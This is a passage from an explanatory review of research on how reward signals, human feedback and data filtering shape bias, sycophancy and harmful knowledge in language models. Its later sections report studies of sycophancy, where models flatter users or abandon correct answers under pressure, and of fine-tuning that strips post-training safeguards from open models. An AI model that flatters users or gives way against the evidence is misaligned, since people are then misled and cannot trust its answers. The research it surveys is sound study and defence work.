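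To test this, Wilson and colleagues started with correct rewards, reversed some of them, and scored how closely the direction of the average update matched its original direction. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative score means a partly opposite one. In one set of tests they chose the rewards to reverse at random, and in the other they reversed those for the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones.

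| Rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Random errors left the direction of the average update unchanged even at a rate of 30%, but they made the update smaller. Reversing a fraction ε of the rewards at random multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% it has 40% of its original size. Errors that followed a rule did far more harm at the same rate. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the answers in this test and scored 0.997, which suggests that its errors were mostly unrelated to each other. In all five models the team examined, majority votes and correct answers gave the same average direction, within the margin of error.

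This doesn't contradict the evidence of collapse, because Wilson and colleagues' training runs were much shorter than the 1,000 updates after which He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed. Even in these short runs, the errors from successive updates built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training on correct answers also remained more useful than training on majority votes. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, it raised the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority votes raised it to 77.2%.

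In both accounts, the problem comes from errors that lean in the same direction. Ding's shared tilt is one example. Wilson and colleagues expect widely held misconceptions to be another, though they didn't test any.

### Rewards that strengthen old habits

Correct rewards can also amplify habits from pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could trace this directly because they had pretrained their own models, of 150 million and one billion parameters. The training data included worked maths solutions in up to three recognisable formats, two in program code and one in ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for right answers to school-level word problems. Within one pass through those problems, the smaller model was writing almost all its solutions in a single format.

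The format that became dominant wasn't always the most common one at the start. One small model initially used one code format for 62% of its solutions and the other for 28%, but after training it used the second almost exclusively. When the team doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the first format became dominant. Its solutions had been less accurate, and that model also ended up less accurate overall. The billion-parameter model moved towards ordinary language, which had been its rarest format.

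These experiments show amplification relative to the model before reinforcement learning. The format that came to dominate was usually the one with the most accurate solutions, so rewarding correct answers would tend to favour it. But nobody chose the format, and the reward depended only on the final number. Any feature that happens to accompany rewarded answers could spread in the same way.

Even random rewards can have this effect. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 24.1 points for rewarding incorrect answers and 29.1 points for rewarding correct ones. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the study,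 reports that the model already reasoned in program code in about 65% of its answers, and that random rewards raised this to more than 90%. Answers that used code were more often right.

A random reward gives the model no information about which habit is useful, so something else must favour code. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the preference for code to clipping, a safeguard in the training method that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability. If the limit were 20%, a token at 1% could rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 85% could rise to 100%. Over many random updates, this can favour what the model already does most.

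Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the question open. It notes that in the original study, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards. It also cites evidence that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the outcome depends on the strength of the starting model.

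*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the prompt also matters. When models were trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a maths instruction. In all these explanations, the model draws on something it learned earlier, whether a style of reasoning or the test problems themselves.

### From maths to social patterns

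Almost all of this evidence comes from maths, where software can extract a final answer and count votes. The formula p(1 − p)(2p − 1) would apply to any question with two possible answers. If a model repeated the knuckle-cracking myth 55% of the time, majority-vote training on that question alone would tend to push it towards repeating the myth every time. If it wrote "he" for 70% of surgeons and the vote were on the pronoun, the training would tend to eliminate "she". Unlike greedy choice, this training changes the model's probabilities, so a different sampling setting may not bring the minority answer back.

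This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured stereotypes. He and colleagues also point out that many tasks outside maths offer no clear way to count votes. A story about a surgeon, for example, has no final answer to extract. A model could still pick up a social pattern from a confidence reward, which needs no vote, or as a side effect of training on something else, though there is little evidence for such side effects.

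In the closest direct test, *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) used majority-vote training on a mixture of maths and harmful requests. They found that it mostly reinforced whichever response a model already gave to the harmful requests, whether refusal or compliance. Training on maths alone changed the model's harmfulness little.

There is better evidence that agreement is a poor guide to truth outside maths. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on five sets of questions with no convenient way to check the answers. Even with 25 times the computation needed for a single answer, voting did not consistently improve accuracy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also warns that methods that look for truth without labels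 can instead pick up some other feature that stands out more to the model.

Neither result shows that the errors would push a model's parameters in the same direction, which is what matters in Wilson and colleagues' account. A stereotype seems more likely to do this than an arithmetic error, because the same association between men and surgery can affect answers to thousands of different questions. Testing this would require repeating their measurements on questions about people.

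One proposed remedy is to take the votes from another model. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained models in pairs and rewarded each for matching the other's majority answer. This improved average scores on seven tests by 3.0 to 7.9% and avoided the collapse they saw when a model used its own votes. It worked best with models from different families, whose errors overlapped less.

Different models can still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. A second model can correct mistakes that only the first makes, but it would probably be much less likely to correct a falsehood or stereotype that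 both had learned from the same web pages.

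## What human feedback corrects, hides or adds

Developers also use human feedback, in which people write example answers for a model to imitate, or compare its answers and choose the better one. There is evidence that this feedback corrects faults learned from unlabelled text when raters can see them in a single answer, but much weaker evidence that it corrects other faults.

### How people's judgements enter training

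Post-training usually begins with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request and a record of which one a rater preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model to give every answer a score r. The scores are set so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

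1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same solution but trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

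Unlike the pretraining loss, this objective doesn't reward the model for matching how often people give or prefer each answer. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. With β = 0.1, the ideal update multiplies the model's odds of giving A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model would then give A 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the ideal, but a slight preference among raters can still make the model strongly favour one answer.

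Some of what is called human feedback also comes from models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that leading commercial models wrote a sizeable part of the example answers in three open training recipes, including the one for Olmo 3. Those models had already gone through preference training, so some of the judgement in the examples comes from them rather than directly from people.

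### Open prejudice and dialect

Post-training corrects some of the harmful patterns that models learn in pretraining. Chat models score well above base models of similar ability on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. When Graf and colleagues planted a commercial slant in pretraining data, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of it from the model.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, measured a similar improvement in openly expressed racial stereotypes. They compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They found the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans, then averaged ratings that people had given those adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3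 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5.

The team then tested the same models without mentioning race. They showed each model a text in either African American English or Standardized American English and measured which adjectives it associated with the writer. Some of the texts were tweets paired with translations, so that only the dialect differed. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

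| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small improvement in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Dialect also affected the models' decisions in imaginary court cases where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models tested, 68.7% of defendants who used African American English were convicted, compared with 62.1% of those who used the standard dialect. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used the standard dialect.

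Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback hides racism on the surface but leaves it unchanged underneath. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit that description. The gap between open and hidden stereotypes grew because the open ones improved, while the hidden ones did not become significantly worse. But the two models are separate releases that may differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement. RoBERTa and T5, two older models trained without human feedback, also gave favourable adjectives when the prompt named the group.

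According to Hofmann and colleagues, common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Rating answers one at a time may be a more general obstacle, because a rater who reads a model's opinion of one writer can't see what it would have said about the same message in another dialect. The bias lies in the difference between the two answers, and each may look acceptable alone. Filters that score one web page at a time miss stereotypes for much the same reason.

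This study's models date from 2019 to 2023, so its figures don't describe current models. Later studies have looked for hidden bias in models that reason in writing before they answer.

### Reasoning that takes longer for unfamiliar pairs

The Implicit Association Test measures people's hidden associations by timing how quickly they sort words. Most people are faster when men's names share a key with career words and women's names with family words than when the pairs are reversed. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the test by counting the tokens a model writes while reasoning. They told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then gave it one name, such as Steve.

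Four of the five models generally used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. On tests about race and gender, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the instruction followed the stereotype.

Extra tokens are weak evidence of prejudice. The models also used more of them to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, so the count may reflect how unusual a combination is in the training data. The task specified which answer to give. Using more tokens to reach the required answer "family" for Steve harms nobody by itself, though Lee and Lai suggest that this could affect the quality of reasoning on harder tasks.

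The refusals are more informative about post-training. Nearly all occurred in the tests that paired white and Black Americans with pleasant and unpleasant words. Both companies had trained their models to avoid offensive content, but the models mostly refused opposite kinds of instruction. In 85% of o3-mini's refusals, the instruction went against a stereotype, for example by pairing Black people with pleasant words and white people with unpleasant ones. In 84% of Claude's refusals, the instruction followed the stereotype.

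Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training probably explains its reversed token counts, but their own analysis doesn't clearly support this. Claude often recognised the test and named it, mostly when the instruction went against the stereotype. In those cases, it used fewer tokens on the race and gender tests.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports such hidden associations in all ten models tested, most strongly about race and socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. The study found that step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly reduce the associations, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, with effects that depend on the model and the kind of bias. Developers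 therefore can't assume that reasoning will reduce bias in a particular model.

### More women in the same order of occupations

A stronger test of post-training follows one model through its stages. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with versions saved after instruction fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

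Each version wrote stories about imaginary workers, with or without a university degree, in 15 occupations. The prompts stated the worker's gender for half of the 19,200 stories and left it open for the rest. Another language model identified the worker's gender in the stories where the prompt had left it open. It was right 90.5% of the time on the stories where the prompt had stated the gender.

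The team reports the change as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a woman rather than a man are twice those in the base model.

| Stage | Odds ratio for a female character | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a share of 50% women to 76%, but a share of 5% only to 14%. All three post-training stages differ clearly from the base model, but their intervals overlap so much that the increases from one stage to the next are uncertain. The largest increase, from the base model to the first stage, also coincides with a change of prompt. The base model continued the opening of a first-person description, while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story. Some of this increase may therefore come from the wording,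 as in the earlier comparison of OLMo 7B with its post-trained versions.

The occupations largely kept their order by share of female characters. Averaged over all four versions, the odds that a character was a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and about 170 times lower for a carpenter than for an artist. If half the artists were women, 89% of the secretaries would be women, but fewer than 1% of the carpenters. These averages can't show whether post-training narrowed the gaps, because they come from a statistical model in which post-training changes the odds by the same factor in every occupation. The separate rates for each occupation are better evidence, and they show that the male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female character after every stage.

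Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the baseline. It counteracts a general tendency to make workers male, but Olmo 3's base model didn't have that tendency. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base model already gave nearly all of them a higher share of women than US labour statistics do. Post-training moved the share of women in the stories further from the workforce figures in all but the most male-dominated jobs. It also made nurses and secretaries, whom people already tend to imagine as women, female more often. Gadhia and colleagues use the workforce as a reference point, not a target.

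The gender balance of the fine-tuning data doesn't explain the change. Female words occur only 7.7% more often than male ones in the 2.1 million examples, an odds ratio of 1.08 compared with an even split. Mentions of the 15 occupations mostly lean male, which should have pushed the stories toward men. The team didn't audit the preference pairs, which might explain the change in the later stages. Fine-tuning might also have taught a general habit, such as avoiding the expected gender, from examples unrelated to these occupations. Experiments on bad advice show that habits can spread this way, but this study didn't test the idea.

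When the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training also made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after fine-tuning and no longer significant after the later stages. A developer who checked only the number of female characters would see progress and miss this difference.

### Animals without a gender

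Women became more common in stories about human workers, but female characters almost disappear in stories about talking animals. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six post-trained models write 23,800 such short stories. In each opening, a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit announced a trip to a river, farm, kitchen or store, and the model continued the story from the animal's arrival. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

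Finkley and colleagues compared the models' stories with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued almost the same opening. The survey used only the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories.

| Stories | Female | Male | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all settings | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

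In stories that gave the animal no gender, the models used "it" or repeated the animal's name, and almost never used "they". Finkley and colleagues say that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. In the river stories alone, the factor was just under five.

They argue that "neutrality bites" because models that avoid gender to prevent bias may erase female characters. They speculate that developers use neutral language as a safeguard, but they tested no base models, so they can't show what post-training changed. They also chose animal stories partly because they expected developers not to have built safeguards for such stories. The survey shows that English speakers often call animals "it", so some of the neutrality may come straight from the training data.

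Neutral language also explains only part of the shortage of female animals. In people's stories, 25% of the gendered animals were female. If the models had kept that proportion and only left more animals without a gender, 8.7% of their river stories would have had a female animal. Only 2.8% did, because the models made just 8% of their gendered animals female. More neutral models didn't have fewer female characters either. Olmo 3 gave no gender in 85% of its stories and had the second-highest share of females (3.2%), while GPT-5.1 gave no gender in only 33% and had 1.8%.

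Olmo 3 appears in both studies, and Finkley and colleagues tested its instruction-following version with seven billion parameters. Post-training made women more common in the model's stories about workers, but it didn't produce a balance among the animals the model gives a gender, where males outnumber females by more than three to one.

### Why raters make answers more alike

Preference training can strengthen the most common pattern even if no rater cares about that pattern. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. The paper links this bias to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read.

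To test this, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and this held for two different base models.

Correctness isn't the only thing that makes an answer helpful, so some of the preference may be for clear writing, which is often predictable too. For the model being trained, the effect would be similar either way. Write p for an answer's probability under the base model, u for its real usefulness and α for the strength of the raters' preference for probable text. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the reward as

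r = u + α ln p

plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Putting this into the ideal solution for preference training makes the new probability proportional to

p^(1 + α/β) × e^(u/β)

When two answers are equally useful, the right-hand factor is the same for both, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of p, as they do at a temperature below 1. If raters find "he" and "she" equally good for a surgeon and α equals β, the exponent is 2. The share of "he" then rises from 70% to 84%, the same as at a temperature of 0.5, but the change is now in the model itself.

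The formula also shows how feedback can correct and sharpen at the same time. With β = 1, if raters gave stories with female surgeons a bonus of two points, the share of "he" in the example would fall to 42%, despite the exponent of 2. Such a bonus can outweigh the sharpening, but only for patterns that raters notice.

The direction of this effect has better support than its size. The team estimated α at about 0.6 from average log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. This matters little for a one-word answer, but using 0.6 for a long answer would greatly exaggerate the sharpening. The experiments measured variety in jokes, poems, dialogue and similar tasks, so applying the result to surgeons is an inference.

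Other kinds of post-training don't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on example answers can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the dataset, bringing it closer to that of the target data. It also notes that earlier research has shown that preference training reduces variety.

Much of the lost variety can be recovered. When asked for one joke about coffee, a post-trained model may give the same joke every time. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for five jokes and the probability of each. Across creative writing tasks, this approach multiplied variety by 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Preference training had made the less common answers less likely without erasing them.

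### Where flattery comes from

If raters reward agreement as well as familiarity, preference training could also add sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For instance, a sycophantic model may drop a correct answer when a user objects. Sycophancy can reinforce popular falsehoods, because the model is likely to confirm one that a user already believes.

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of what raters preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies mathematically how training on such preferences, or choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, affects agreement with false claims. For example, if a model agrees with a user's false claim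 in 30% of its answers and the reward model always scores agreement higher, choosing the highest-scoring of four answers would produce agreement 76% of the time.

Yang and colleagues checked this explanation against what happens during training. They ran three tests of sycophancy on Olmo 3 and two other open model families after each main stage. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Models that had only gone through instruction fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. These are the results for Olmo 3:

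| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with a user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flattering or indulgent personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Olmo 3 accounts for three of the four increases after preference training, but all three are small. Its agreement with users' opinions changed most, by 11.7 points, in the final stage, where software rather than a rater checks the answers. The base model scored highest for abandoning correct answers, but base models often produce malformed answers that are hard to grade.

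The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* is stronger than the evidence supports. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by a pattern of internal activity that Yang and colleagues had linked to sycophancy. Preferences therefore pushed the models toward sycophancy. The team argues that fine-tuning matters more because its examples were about as sycophantic on average and 7 to 43 times as numerous. But many of those examples were written by models that had themselves been trained on preferences, so preferences could still be an indirect source. The models studied are also small by current standards.

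Huang and Cai (2026) report a broader study in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 snapshots from the training of 30 open models. They gave each snapshot a short moral story and a ready-made verdict on it. A simulated user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave its verdict again. Half of the ready-made verdicts were "wrong" and half "acceptable" regardless of the story, so giving in to the user sometimes corrected a mistake. The neutral remark served as a control, because models often change their verdict without any pressure.

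In most of the models, this tendency to give way was present before post-training, which strengthened or weakened it. In Olmo 3 it appeared late in pretraining, when the developers began to add text containing instructions. Before that, disagreement made the model switch its answer 24 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps of the change, the difference was 59 points. Not every form of sycophancy starts so early. Huang and Cai report that *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found base models mostly kept their own correct answers under a plain challenge, while post-trained models often gave them up.

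Post-training had a much clearer effect on which questions a model gave in to the user on. For models that went through fine-tuning and then DPO, the base model predicted the final model's weak points poorly, the fine-tuned version predicted some of them, and the version after DPO usually predicted most. In one story, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the probability that the model switched rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model, although both came from the same Llama base model.

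Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which a 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 gave way most. A list made from the model's own DPO stage was 90% right, while one made from another model with the same base was 50% right. Two models with similar average scores can fail on different questions, so a developer who reuses a related model's list of weak points could miss half of those in its own model.

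## What changing the data can and cannot fix

Post-training leaves much of what a model learned in pretraining intact. Developers can also change the pretraining data by deleting harmful text, labelling or rewriting it, or altering how often each group appears. Deletion works well when the unwanted pattern is confined to particular documents, as technical facts are, but much less well when it appears throughout the corpus.

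### Removing documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering can stop a model from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used exam questions on subjects such as virology and gene editing as a harmless stand-in for such facts. A language model listed technical terms from about 24,000 documents on these subjects, and the researchers then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.42% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of pretraining and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

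The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. When the models trained on filtered data had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. The team found no drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology.

The main advantage of filtering is that it is harder to undo by fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo those safeguards. The filtered models still did badly on the questions after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the best post-training safeguard in the comparison but had no effect on the filtered models.

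O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 training steps as much protection in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think obtaining good training text would be harder. The biology documents they used come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding the post-training safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together. The team also tried adding false documents about the dangerous subjects to try to confuse the model. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned the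 vocabulary from them.

### Removing single tokens

Deleting harmful documents also deletes the harmless text in them, and a model can still learn from short harmful passages in the documents that remain. GPT-2 picked up some French in a similar way, from phrases quoted in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this case as a reason to filter tokens instead of documents.

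Researchers tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge while keeping related science. They used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the corpus. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

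When placeholders replaced medical tokens in the training data, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead made it equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Restoring the lost ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining.

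A model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered from its training data, but this may depend on how the data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

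### Why a stereotype is a harder target

Results for toxic text have been less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models trained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than those trained on unfiltered text. They tested the models from one of these studies themselves and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

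They suggest that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to remove. Knowledge of a laboratory method is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents has little chance of inferring it. Abuse requires no such knowledge, because a model can make an insult from words that appear in millions of harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about refusals. A model that has never learned to predict medical terms can easily recognise them as unfamiliar, but the words in a toxic sentence appear many times in its training data in other contexts.

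This is still a hypothesis, and the line between knowledge and behaviour isn't sharp. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from a corpus, their base model chose harmful actions less often, which is a change in behaviour rather than knowledge.

Stereotypes are harder to filter than abuse because most of the sentences that carry them are harmless. Suppose a corpus contains a million mentions of a surgeon's gender, 70% of them male, and 10,000 of the male mentions are on openly sexist pages. A perfect filter for sexism would remove those pages and lower the male share only to 69.7%. To lower it much further, the developer would have to delete or rewrite harmless sentences about male surgeons. Deduplication has the same limitation.

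### Text about minorities

Filters can also remove the wrong text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found an early sign of this in GPT-2. They tested four ways to make the model less abusive without changing its pretraining data. One fine-tuned it on harmless comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to guide its output. They then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

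One of the methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the white-aligned tweets before treatment, and almost 400 times as high with another method at its strongest setting. Human readers who compared continuations also found the treated models more likely to change the subject after a prompt in African American English.

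Xu and colleagues blame the examples of toxic text that all four methods depend on. People who label such examples often don't know the dialect and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the words for these groups appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on similar labels could make the same mistakes.

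In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers used as pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, and recorded which sentences mentioned people of a particular gender or region. The word list for sexual terms, which developers used to clean C4, showed the largest differences between groups. It flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women, 47% for men and 99% for Central Americans.

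These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not web text in general. If the other three filters rarely flag mentions of transgender people, the sexual word list will account for a larger share of the flags on those sentences, even if it removes them no more often than other sentences. The figure for Central Americans could also come from a few pornographic sites, since the analysis included any region with at least 50 sentences. Results also varied by filter. The list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the Central American sentences.

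There is also some evidence that the filters are too strict. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One sentence they would have kept praised a story's characters, including a drag queen. The team chose many of the 500 because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so 88.5% isn't an estimate of how often the filters are wrong overall. However, 2,948 sentences passed all four filters even though a separate safety model classed them as toxic or as misrepresenting a group.

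A filter that removes more text about one group than another changes the proportions that the model learns, though often not by much. Suppose 30% of the surgeons mentioned in a corpus are women, and a filter removes 10% of the mentions of women and 5% of the mentions of men. The women's share falls to 28.9%. The effect is likely to be more serious for a group or dialect that is already rare, because the model may then have too few examples to learn from.

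### Models that have seen too little abuse

A model trained on little abusive text may also be harder to steer away from producing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, while the share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. The researchers then tried several ways to make each model less toxic.

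One of these was steering. The researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic text from harmless text, and shifted the activity towards the harmless side while the model wrote. The table shows the output's average toxicity, rated from 0 to 100 by an automatic tool. The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* and ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minorities.

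| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
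| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it, as expected. After every treatment, it was the less toxic of the two. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares.

Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has independent directions, so the directions for some concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, where each v is a direction of length one. The value is 0 when a concept has a direction to itself and 1 when it shares its direction completely with another. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training overlapped more with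 the others, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs those concepts. In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity were slightly better at detecting toxic text when the model had been trained on 4chan data.

Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which the table doesn't show. Strong steering raised the loss on such text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model whose training data included 4chan, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 in the other. Comparing the two at a similar loss is fairer, which means using medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the other. The 4chan model is then still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but no better on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3). The results for preference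 training are better evidence, because the loss was nearly the same in both models.

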